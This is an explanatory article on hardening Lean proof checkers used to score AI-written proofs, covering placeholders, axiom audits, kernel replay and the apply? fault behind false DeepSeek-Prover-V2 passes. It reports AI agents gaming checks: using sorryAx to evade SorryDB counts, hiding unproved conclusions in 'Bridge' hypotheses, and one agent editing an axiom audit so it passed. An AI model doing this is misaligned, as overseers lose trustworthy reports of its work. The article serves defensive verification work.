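# Hardening proof-checking pipelines used to score AI submissions

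## From a submitted file to a "proof checked" verdict

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics in enough detail for a machine to check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls the result a formal proof, meaning one that goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, Lean was meant to combine the convenience of automated tools with a small logical core that other people could reimplement.

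Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a community library that, according to Hales, has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite it from Mathlib.

AI systems now write Lean faster than anyone can read it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce. Leaderboards, competitions and training runs therefore use a program to accept or reject each proof, and turn the result into a score.

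### One theorem, from source text to score

A complete Lean theorem can fit on one line:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

A submitted theorem consists of a name, a statement and a proof, in that order. Lean's parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then fills in everything the author left out, such as the type of 2 and 4 (natural numbers) and which addition the plus sign means. Along the way, it expands macros, which are shorthand for longer syntax.

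The word `by` introduces a tactic, a command that constructs part of the proof. The tactic here, `decide`, works on statements that a mechanical procedure can settle as true or false. Its output is a proof term, the fully explicit object that Lean will check. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* prints the term for this theorem:

```
of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))
```

This term means that the procedure for "2 + 2 = 4" returns true, and that a statement holds if its procedure returns true. The term itself contains no arithmetic. The kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof term follows the rules of Lean's logic, does the arithmetic when it checks the term: it runs the procedure and gets true.

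A shorter proof, `rfl`, amounts to "both sides are equal by definition". Rothgang (2024), in *Why is `2+2=4 := rfl`?*, asked the Lean community how that could possibly work, and Johan Commelin answered that the kernel unfolds the definition of addition until the left side becomes 4. (For natural numbers it also has shortcuts.)

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking its type. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel checks that the theorem's name is new and its statement is well formed, infers the type of the proof term, and compares that type with the statement. If they match, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, Lean's table of everything declared so far. It also adds axioms to this table, which have a statement but no proof, and later proofs can cite them like theorems.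 Lean's usual logic includes three axioms.

When Lean reaches the end of the file, it writes the new declarations to a compiled `.olean` file, so other files can import the theorem without processing the source again.

To reach a verdict, a grader can run Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for judging submissions, on a challenge file and a solution file. The grader writes the challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` (a placeholder) in place of the proof, and the submitter provides the solution file. The sample configuration on Reservoir also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. For the one-line example, Comparator checks that the submitted `four` has the same statement as the grader's `four`, that the kernel accepts its proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

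### Why most of Lean needs no trust

If `decide` had a bug and produced the same term for "2 + 2 = 5", the kernel would run the procedure, get false, and reject the proof. It would also reject an invalid proof from any other buggy tactic or from a language model that guesses, because it checks the proof term regardless of how it was found. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the goal as "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it" in code small enough to inspect.

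Everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be right is the trusted base. It is larger than the kernel.

The kernel checks the proof of a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line "Fermat's Last Theorem" that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. So the elaborator doesn't have to be trusted for proofs, but a reader who looks only at the source text does rely on it to translate the statement as intended.

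Metaprograms are a bigger worry for a grader. A metaprogram is code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, and it can change how Lean reads the rest. Tactics are metaprograms, and a submitter can write new ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that each command can extend the syntax for the next, and that commands can perform arbitrary input and output, including reading and writing files. Lean's own code always sends a new declaration to the kernel before adding it to the environment, but a contrived metaprogram can bypass this step.

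*Type Checking in Lean 4* applies its claim that tactics need not be trusted only to exported proofs, which are written out as plain data for a separate checker. Anyone who relies on Lean's own report of success is also trusting the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the running program. Both approaches require trusting the operating system and hardware.

### The claims inside one verdict

"Compilation is not verification", write Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs. A "proof checked" label bundles at least seven claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

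1. The file compiled. This fails if the grader's version of Lean or Mathlib differs from the submitter's, or if the build runs out of memory.
2. No step is missing. A lemma that the proof cites may itself end in a placeholder.
3. The proof uses only permitted axioms. A submitter can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then cite it.
4. The statement is the one the grader set. The file may prove a weaker theorem under the right name, or change the notation so that the same text means something else.
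5. The kernel really saw the proof. A metaprogram can put an unchecked theorem straight into the environment.
6. The kernel is correct. A bug can make it accept a proof of something false.
7. Nobody tampered with the machine. Code in the submission runs during the build and could alter the checker or its output.

These problems have occurred in practice. Even compiling a proof can be hard. The Xena post describes running out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof and finishing only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three published proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used a kernel bug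 to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple repeated calculation on whole numbers (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026), and a second checker also missed the error.

Even if all seven claims hold, the score can mislead, because the grader's own statement may not capture the problem it came from. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, and some problems are counted more than once because they appear in several copies of a benchmark. But 398 findings come with a mechanical certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample to the "theorem" or a proof that nothing can satisfy its hypotheses. A prover that gets a point for a statement with impossible hypotheses has proved the statement it was given, so it hasn't cheated.

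Formal statements can also cover less than the prose they accompany. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that the code did.

### Honest and malicious attempts

The number of these claims that need active checking depends on who wrote the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls an attempt honest when its goal is a valid proof. Honest work can contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other metaprograms, but not code whose only purpose is to get around the system, such as a debugging option that turns off the kernel's checking. Malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the machine.

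The manual then puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class. This makes more sense as a precaution than as a description of motive, since plenty of AI-written proofs are ordinary. If no person has looked at the file, nobody can vouch that it is honest, so the checks have to work without assuming that it is.

### The manual's ladder of checks

The manual arranges its checks in order of strength, each one adding to the protection of those above it in the table.

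| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of the statement as Lean read it. Catches unfinished goals, a `sorry` in the theorem itself and honest bugs in tactics | The imported libraries: honest authors, correct definitions, no unsound axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms behind the theorem and everything it cites, which exposes placeholders further down | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
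| lean4checker | Replays the stored declarations through the kernel in a fresh process. Catches theorems that a metaprogram slipped in unchecked | Well-formed `.olean` files, an uncompromised machine, and no trick that changes how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator | Builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proofs, compares statements with the challenge file and can run several kernels | The sandbox, Comparator's own code, Lean's logic, the challenge file, and the absence of a bug common to every kernel used |

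A clean command-line build, with no errors or warnings, gives the same assurance as the tick marks. Lean has since incorporated lean4checker as `leanchecker`. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has also had a `lake check` command, which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, presents `lake check` as part of the response to AI agents that are "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel.

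Of the checks in the table, only Comparator compares the theorem statement with a reference statement. The others rely on a person to read the theorem and confirm that it is the right one.

The manual is not quite consistent about when to use Comparator. It recommends the tool whenever a proof might be malicious, which by the manual's own definition covers every unreviewed AI proof. Later it describes the same step as necessary only in "high risk scenarios", and lists proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and unaligned AI. The broader advice is safer for anyone scoring AI submissions.

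### What a grader needs that a mathematician does not

A mathematician using Lean has usually written the statement, knows roughly why it is true, and wants to find out whether the proof has a hole. Accidents are unlikely to fool such a user, because if the elaborator misread the statement, the wrong version would still have to type-check and the planned proof would still have to work on it. Someone reading another person's work can ask the questions from the Xena post quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*: does the Lean statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a kernel bug? Answering them might take an afternoon, or much longer if the definitions run to thousands of lines.

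A grader has little time to check each file. Xin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, as sampling thousands of candidate proofs at each step and checking every one. Their service, AXLE, had handled over 500 million requests by June 2026. Nobody reads submissions at that volume, and the model is rewarded for whatever passes. Thousands of attempts can hit a fault that one honest user would rarely meet, and training then makes the model more likely to exploit it again. Xin and colleagues warn that a checker that lets through placeholders, unsound axioms or altered statements "would teach the policy [the model in training] to game the reward".

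Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat that a checker for submitted proofs should report the axioms behind each declaration and compare the candidate's statement with a reference of the same name. Rute did not want it to rely on `#print axioms`, which is user-interface code and may have bugs. When Comparator appeared, Rute (2025) welcomed it in *Does anyone use Comparator?* as the right kind of tool for AI work, where the target theorem is fixed and someone else supplies the proof. Rute also urged people to stress-test the tool, which was then at best a beta version.

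The obstacle to using stricter checkers is their running time. Xin and colleagues ran three checkers on the same 1,000 requests from AXLE's users. AXLE's own checker, `verify_proof`, took a median of about 1 second. SafeVerify, a community tool, took about 10 seconds, and Comparator took about 96 and left 62 requests unfinished at the ten-minute limit. Much of the difference comes from replay, in which the two slower tools send every declaration through a kernel again. `verify_proof` skips this step and relies on everything in the environment having already passed the kernel. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a submission with the right metaprogram can therefore get an invalid proof accepted. They judge the risk small for typical AI-generated proofs and recommend the stricter tools for untrusted code from outside.

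This directly contradicts the Lean manual, which would count those same proofs as untrusted. The faster check did give the same verdict as Comparator on all 938 requests where Comparator finished, but 880 of those were rejections. A false pass (a submission scored as proved when the required statement was not) could only have appeared among the other 58, and finding none in 58 is still compatible with a false-pass rate of around 5%.

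## Placeholders that stand in for missing proofs

People usually write a long Lean proof by stating the lemmas they expect to need, checking that the main theorem follows from them, and then proving each one. They write `sorry` wherever a proof is still missing. `admit` does the same job inside a tactic proof. AI provers work this way too. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose model sketched each proof with a `sorry` at every step, and a smaller prover then tried to fill the gaps.

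Lean's elaborator turns `sorry` and `admit` into `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies a proof of any statement, including a false one. The kernel accepts the proof because proofs may use axioms. An incomplete file therefore compiles, and Lean only prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'".

### Placeholders that nobody typed

Lean also inserts placeholders itself. When the elaborator meets an error, such as a misspelt lemma name, it logs the error and puts `sorryAx` in place of the broken piece so that it can keep checking the file for other problems. It marks this placeholder as synthetic. If a later error message contains a synthetic placeholder, Lean hides the message because it is probably a consequence of the first error. Hiding the message is safe only if any code that creates a synthetic placeholder logs an error first. Zhu (2025) describes this convention in *apply? might suppress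 other warnings/errors*.

Some tactics leave placeholders as well. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and suggests them. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with a placeholder anyway. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a long discussion that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's chat, Eric Wieser gave the likely reason, which is that without the placeholder, users would see an annoying "unsolved goals" error on a goal they were still working on. The placeholder is convenient for a person at an editor, but a program that only looks for errors can mistake the unfinished proof for a complete one.

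### Three ways to find a placeholder

The simplest detector searches the submitted text for `sorry` and `admit`. It wrongly flags a finished proof with the comment "no sorry left here", and it misses a proof that ends in an unsuccessful `apply?`, because that proof contains neither word.

In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a more careful text filter. Their system looks for small facts missing from Mathlib, states them in Lean and asks a language model to prove them. It accepts a proof if Lean reports no errors and the model's code passes what they call a proof-bypass screen. The screen strips out comments, which avoids the false alarm above. It then rejects `sorry`, `admit` and `sorryAx`, along with new top-level `axiom`, `constant` and `opaque` declarations, which could add unproved assumptions. Of the benchmark's 4,028 statements, 1,506 have proofs that passed.

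An unfinished `apply?` could still get through under these rules, because the tactic's name isn't on the list and Lean's message about the placeholder is a warning, not an error. Adding `apply?` to the list would catch this but cause some false alarms, since the tactic sometimes does find a lemma that finishes the goal. It wouldn't catch other tactics that leave placeholders.

Compiler warnings are better here, because Lean issues them after elaboration, when it no longer matters how the placeholder got there. But Lean only warns about a declaration whose own statement or proof contains one:

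```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

Lean warns about `helper` but not about `headline`. A grader that checks every warning in the file will detect the placeholder. If `helper` is in an imported file, though, the output for the submitted file may show no warnings.

Benchmarks usually state their problems with `sorry` in place of the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean treats each problem stated this way as an established fact, so a prover could "solve" it by citing it. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that a statement is well formed without adding it to the environment, so a prover cannot cite it.

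Warnings can also fail to reach the reader. Lean's usual editor, VS Code, displays at most 500 messages, and in one of the DeepSeek proofs discussed below, `apply?` printed about 800 lines of suggestions.

The third detector looks for `sorryAx` among the theorem's dependencies. The command `#print axioms headline` lists it, even though the gap is in `helper`. The detector ignores comments and works whichever tactic left the placeholder and whichever file it is in. This makes it the best of the three, but it isn't enough alone. In Lean 4.19.0, Zhu found a theorem with a `sorry` in its proof for which the command reported no axioms. Lean had never added that theorem to the kernel's environment, and the command skipped it. The build did report an error, so a grader that required both an error-free build and a clean axiom list would have rejected the proof.

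### The `apply?` fault

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out at the end of April 2025 in a large version with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. Ren and colleagues checked its proofs with Lean 4.9.0, then about ten months old. They reported that the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark taken from an American university mathematics competition. They also reported, with surprise, that the small model had solved 13 problems that the large one could not, often using library functions about cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets, including infinite ones). They presented this as a skill the model had discovered in training.

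On 1 May Wang Jingting wrote in Jiang's thread that both example proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Pietro Monticone ran them in Lean 4.9.0 and confirmed they were incomplete, then found a third among the proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a benchmark of school-competition problems.

Each "proof" left out the hard part. One of the Putnam problems, 2005 A4, concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The solver must show that ab ≤ n if some a × b block contains only 1s. The "proof" rewrote both sides as cardinal numbers and left the inequality to `apply?`. The miniF2F problem follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which the "proof" also left to `apply?`. The other Putnam problem, 2007 B4, asks for the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy an equation.

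The next day Zhu reduced the proofs to an example a few lines long that appeared to prove `False`, a statement with no proof, and worked out what had gone wrong:

1. `apply?` found nothing that finished the goal, printed its suggestions and closed the goal with a synthetic placeholder. It logged no error, which broke the convention.
2. The proof contained a second, unrelated mistake. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the proof brought in a universe that the theorem's statement did not mention. In the Putnam proofs, the functions about cardinal numbers did this. Lean 4.9.0 treats it as an error.
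3. The message for this error contained the synthetic placeholder, so Lean hid it as the consequence of an earlier error. There was no earlier error.
4. The hidden error still stopped elaboration, just before the step that sends a theorem to the kernel. The warning about `sorry` comes from that same step, so it never appeared either.

The run produced no theorem, but it gave no error and no warning about a placeholder. Zhu's short example passed even when the build was set to fail on any warning.

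Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, classed this as a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. The kernel had accepted nothing false, and any later line that cited the "theorem" would have failed because no such theorem existed. Morrison argued that an AI pipeline should itself verify that the theorem it is scoring is in the environment. Jason Rute replied that Lean needed to provide robust, easy-to-use grading tools, because people would otherwise be too lazy to use them. Both points seem right, since the missing check is trivial but few people would have guessed that an ordinary tactic could make a theorem disappear without a message.

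Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the standard checks and asked which would have caught the fault. Other people on the chat ran several of them, with these results on Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| REPL (the interface through which programs send code to Lean, and apparently DeepSeek's only check) | Missed |
| Messages in the editor | Missed |
| `lake build` | Missed |
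| lean4checker | Missed, because Lean had stored no theorem to replay |
| `#print axioms` | Caught: "unknown constant" |
| Rob Lewis's autograder, written for marking students' homework | Caught: "Declaration not found in submission" |
| SafeVerify | Caught: "not found in submission" |

Replay is otherwise one of the strongest checks on the list, but it failed here because it only examines what a file contains. The successful checks all started from the name of a theorem that was supposed to be in the file. `#print axioms` caught the fault only through an error about a missing name. It never printed `sorryAx`, so a script that only searched its output for `sorryAx` would have passed all three proofs.

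A newer version of Lean would also have helped. Since version 4.13.0, Lean checks universes later, so the theorem reaches the environment with its placeholder and the usual warning appears. On Lean 4.15.0, the autograder rejects Zhu's example with the message "Proof contains sorry". Zhu then found a related form of the bug that still worked in the latest release at the time, and the Lean developers fixed it in 4.20.0.

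### What happened to the scores

DeepSeek's headline miniF2F score did not change, because it covers only the benchmark's test half (217 of 244 problems, or 88.9%) and the false pass was in the validation half. The validation count drops from 222 to 221. Volunteers re-checked all 439 released miniF2F proofs using SafeVerify, which its developer adapted to Lean 4.9.0 for the purpose. Every other proof passed, although one needed a machine with more memory. *ProofGate*, a later audit of published proofs, found no `sorry` in DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. It counted 438 of them, one fewer than DeepSeek released, so it may have left out the known bad one.

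The PutnamBench results are less clear. Both false passes came from the small model, so they don't affect the large model's score of 49, but they do affect the combined total of 62 that Ren and colleagues reported. If both are among the 13 problems credited only to the small model, as the paper implies, the total is at most 60. It could be lower, because Zhu strongly suspected the same fault in every proof where the small model used the cardinal-number functions. On 6 May Rute wrote that the people on the chat did not know the true figure, because DeepSeek had not published its PutnamBench proofs, but expected it to end up close to 49. By then DeepSeek had sent the proofs for checking to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard.

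The paper's own results suggest that something was wrong. The small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, but only 11 when it reasoned first. The large model solved 16 without reasoning. On the paper's four other benchmarks, the small model without reasoning did worse than both. False passes would explain the reversal, but without the proofs this is a guess.

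DeepSeek also used Lean's verdict as the reward in training, so a false pass received the same reward as a real proof, whether or not the model exploited the fault deliberately.

### When placeholders are allowed

Some graders can't ban placeholders, because the files they work on are unfinished. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,663 placeholders from 78 active Lean projects and tests AI provers on 1,000 of them. Each task is to fill one `sorry`, but the same file, or even the same theorem, may contain others.

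The verifier accepts a solution if the modified file compiles, the number of `sorry`s has fallen by exactly one, and the remaining ones have the same goals as before. The condition on the count rules out a common way of appearing to make progress, which is to replace one `sorry` with several. In one example in the paper, the specialised model Goedel-Prover replaced a single `sorry` with an outline containing five new ones. The condition on goals stops a solution from moving the difficulty into a later placeholder.

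Some of the AI agents got around this by using `sorryAx` directly instead of writing `sorry`, which evidently kept the gap out of the count. Letson and colleagues added a script to remove `sorryAx` and suggest SafeVerify or lean4checker as future improvements. Neither would work without changes, because if the theorem still has other legitimate gaps, `sorryAx` will be among its axioms whether or not the prover completed its part. The verifier would have to inspect the prover's part of the proof separately from the rest of the theorem.

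Even an honest solution may depend on another unfinished lemma in the same project. The counting rule allows this, and such projects normally grow this way. A solved SorryDB task therefore means that one gap has been filled, which may still leave the theorem far from fully proved.

Other graders allow particular lemmas to remain unproved. AXLE, for example, lets its user list the names of theorems that may contain `sorry`. This is useful for scoring a proof that assumes a known result nobody has formalised yet. The axiom list is again too coarse, because it shows that the theorem depends on `sorryAx` but not which lemma introduces it. The checker has to check each declaration and reject any placeholder outside the permitted lemmas. The grader also has to fix the statements of those lemmas in advance. Otherwise a submitter could restate the whole problem as a permitted lemma, leave it unproved,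 and cite it.

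## Auditing the axioms a proof depends on

Besides using `sorry`, a submitter can leave a statement unproved by declaring it as an axiom, and Lean won't print a warning. An axiom audit lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other results, and compares the list with the axioms the grader permits.

### The three standard axioms

Most graders permit the three axioms of Lean's usual logic.

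`propext`, short for propositional extensionality, states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, so either can replace the other anywhere. Lean's manual calls this "relatively uncontroversial". Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, notes that it fits a set-theoretic interpretation in which a proposition is either the empty set or one fixed set with a single element, so two equivalent propositions are the same set.

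The axiom `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, which is a new type built from an existing type and a relation on it. If the relation is "leaves the same remainder on division by 7", then 3 and 10 become the same element. Mathematicians use quotients constantly. In Lean, `Quot.sound` also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type is non-empty and returns an element of it, without a method for finding one. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) describes a heated debate over choice between constructivists and other mathematicians, most of whom eventually accepted it because it is so useful. For example, proving that every vector space has a basis requires it.

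Lean also relies on choice for the law of excluded middle, which states that every proposition p either holds or doesn't. The textbook's proof goes like this:

1. Let U contain the proposition True, and let V contain the proposition False. If p holds, let both also contain every other proposition.
2. Use choice to pick a member u of U and a member v of V. If p fails, u has to be True and v has to be False. The definitions of U and V therefore give two cases: either p holds, or u and v differ.
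3. If p holds, U and V have the same members. The other two axioms make them equal, so choice picks the same member from each. If u and v differ, then, p cannot hold.

The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes the three axioms as "known to be consistent". In *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, Ho (2024) asked the Lean community for a reference, and Alex J. Best recommended Mario Carneiro's master's thesis.

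Ordinary proofs routinely use these axioms. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) reports an axiom scan of 175 declarations in its Lean code, of which 154 used all three and 11 used none. A grader that accepted only axiom-free proofs would reject most of modern mathematics.

### How `#print axioms` builds its list

The command `#print axioms` searches the environment. Lean's documentation for the underlying code, `collectAxioms`, shows that it keeps a set of names already visited and a list of axioms found. It proceeds as follows:

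1. Start at the theorem and mark it as visited.
2. Find every constant (every named declaration) that occurs in its statement or its proof term.
3. Visit each new constant and repeat step 2 there.
4. Add any constant that is an axiom to the list, and follow the constants in its statement too.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to visit.

Here is a file with four declarations, one of them a false axiom:

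```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
axiom double_two : double 2 = 5
theorem step : double 2 = 5 := double_two
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := step
```

Running `#print axioms result` leads through the file like this:

| Declaration visited | Constants from this file that it mentions | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| `result` | `step` | |
| `step` | `double`, `double_two` | |
| `double` | none | |
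| `double_two` | `double`, already visited | `double_two` |

The search also covers Lean's own definitions of numbers, addition and equality, which add no axioms here. The command reports that `result` depends on `double_two`.

The report doesn't show how the theorem came to depend on the axiom. The `#print dependents` command in Batteries, a library of extensions to Lean, helps trace this by listing the theorems that depend on an unwanted axiom and the theorems that cause the dependency.

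The collector has had bugs. A Lean release note describes a fix for a version that skipped the second half of step 4 and so missed axioms mentioned only by other axioms. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, found that the list could also omit an axiom used only to justify a replacement in compiled code. Running a second tool doesn't necessarily help. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), Thomas Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify used the same collector and would therefore return the same empty list as `#print axioms` for the unfinished theorem.

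### Permitted lists and banned lists

A grader can't rely on banning known bad axioms such as `sorryAx`, because anyone can declare new ones. Dvořák (2022), in *Alias for sorry*, wanted several differently named versions of `sorry` that `#print axioms` would list separately, and Reid Barton replied that a user could declare axioms called `sorry2`, `sorry3` and so on. Dvořák wanted them for organising unfinished work, but a submitter could use the same method to get around a ban. A grader that permits only three listed axioms rejects any such addition, whatever its name.

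Judging each new axiom on its merits isn't practical, because Lean cannot check whether an axiom is consistent with the rest of its logic. The *Axioms* chapter gives an example of an inconsistent axiom that looks reasonable. It concerns functions that rearrange or shorten lists of any type. Such a function would be expected to treat all types alike, so changing each element before applying it should give the same result as changing each element afterwards. This is a theorem in some programming languages, but Lean's classical logic allows a function that empties lists of natural numbers and returns all other lists unchanged. Adding the expected rule as an axiom therefore makes it possible to prove False.

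Checking a proof's axioms against a permitted list sometimes rejects a valid proof. For example, AXLE's release notes describe a bug that made `verify_proof` mistake a proof's module dependencies for disallowed axioms. A false rejection is still better than a false pass, because the submitter will complain about a rejection but nobody is likely to report a false pass.

Which axioms to allow depends on the task. Brasca (2025), in *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, needed to keep `Classical.choice` out of a project on synthetic differential geometry, a theory that conflicts with classical logic, while allowing one axiom specific to the project. A grader may also set a problem that assumes an axiom. The documentation for AXLE's *verify_proof* describes an option for this, which requires the submission to redeclare the axiom with the same name, universe parameters and type. If only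 the name had to match, a submission could use it for an axiom that states something else.

Allowing axioms by name pattern is less secure than listing their exact names. Since Lean 4.29.0, `native_decide` has created a separate axiom for each computation, so a grader that allows the tactic cannot list all the names in advance. AXLE's documentation suggests a pattern that covers every such axiom for a given theorem, but warns that patterns "do not defend against an adversary deliberately crafting malicious axioms with matching names" and advises against using them with untrusted code. A submitter could declare the unsolved problem itself as an axiom with a name that fits the pattern, and the audit would accept it as one generated by `native_decide`.

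### What the list leaves out

This theorem uses no axioms:

```
theorem result (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h
```

The theorem states that if 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is true. The false assumption is now a hypothesis of the theorem, so the collector, which finds only axioms, does not report it.

Hypotheses are a normal part of mathematics, so a checker can't forbid them. *Learn then Bet* (2026) keeps its statistical assumptions separate from Lean's three axioms and displays them in a challenge file for readers to review. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker--Debreu--Koopmans* (2026) reports clean axiom audits for its main theorems, and notes beside them that the audits do not count the "bridge hypotheses", which are visible assumptions in the theorem statements.

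Definitions can cause a similar problem. If a file defines "prime" so that every number qualifies, it can prove that every number is prime without any axioms. For a competition problem, comparing the statement and its definitions with the grader's version deals with both issues. After that check, extra hypotheses on a helper lemma don't affect the final result, because the main proof must establish them before using the lemma. They do make a half-finished project look more complete than it is.

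The audit also doesn't show whether the kernel has checked the proofs it traverses. An invalid proof that a metaprogram added to the environment without a kernel check may use only standard axioms, so replay is still necessary even when the audit finds no others.

### Running the audit out of the submitter's reach

Many projects run their audits as part of the build. Lean's manual recommends combining `#print axioms` with `#guard_msgs`, which reports an error if a message differs from the expected text, so that a library update can't introduce a new axiom unnoticed. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) describes a wider audit of all 6,709 declarations in one part of a Lean development, including private ones. The build fails if any of them depends on an axiom outside the standard three. The Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration on algebraic laws, audits every result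 that carries a particular tag, as David Renshaw explained in Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*.

These audits work well when the people writing the proofs also want the audit to be right. They are less reliable when a grader adds `#print axioms result` to the end of an untrusted file, because Lean runs the submitter's metaprograms before it reaches that line. Those metaprograms could change what the command means, alter the environment it searches, or print the expected answer.

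Moving the command to a new file that imports the submission isn't enough, because the import can also change Lean's syntax. It is safer for the grader to call the collector from its own program in a fresh process, and safer still to audit exported data, as Comparator does. The list of permitted axioms also has to be stored where the submitter can't edit it.

### The audits in the MIP* = RE project

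Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) document these problems in unusual detail in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*. MIP* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. The project formalised one important component, which concerns a test of whether the provers' answers come from a low-degree polynomial. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean over 63 days under human supervision.

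The project added its axiom audit because of an early mistake. On 15 April 2026 it merged a theorem from classical complexity theory with a `sorry` in place of its proof. An automated issue tracker found `sorryAx` among the theorem's dependencies, and the project reverted the change the same day. On 16 April it turned the unproved result into an explicit hypothesis and added an audit that runs `collectAxioms` during every build. In the completed project, the audit contains 68 assertions that a declaration uses only standard axioms and 228 that one does not depend on `sorryAx`. The build fails if any assertion is false.

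Making the premise a hypothesis was a reasonable repair because it let readers see what the theorem assumed. The finished quantum theorem did not need the premise. But adding a hypothesis can also hide missing work from an audit, and agents did this repeatedly. One theorem took as input a package, `SelfImprovementBridgePackage`, that contained the conclusions the theorem was supposed to prove. Nobody filed an issue about the package for 31 days.

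By 29 April, the project had only one explicit `sorry` left, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 declarations in its plan were still not fully formalised. When agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten.

Lu and colleagues added two text scanners to look for this. One flags words such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions" in declarations linked to the paper's results, and the other flags hypotheses that closely resemble the conclusion. When they ran the final version of the word scanner on older snapshots, it found 63 suspect declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May, the day it began blocking merges. That drop is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent could avoid being flagged by choosing another name. Reviewers also compared the statements with the paper.

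The paper proves that the Laplacian of a graph equals a particular matrix expression. An early draft defined the Laplacian as that expression, so the equation was true by definition and its proof was one word. Neither the kernel nor the axiom audit flagged this, because the proof was valid. Automated reviewers caught the bad definition after 29 days.

On 20 May, an agent tampered with the axiom audit during an automated repair session. The audit was correctly failing because an important theorem depended on a helper lemma that still contained a `sorry`, and the project already had that lemma on record as unfinished. To make the check pass, the agent added the `sorry` axiom to the audit's lists of expected axioms for two results. Another audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored the strict lists and proved the lemma, and the loosened version never reached the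 main branch.

Lu and colleagues found no other case of an agent loosening these lists, but this agent could do so because the lists were in the code it was repairing. The project already protected its review instructions from such edits by having reviewers load them from the main branch, so an agent's proposed changes could not affect the review of its own work. A grader should likewise keep its list of permitted axioms where submissions cannot change it.

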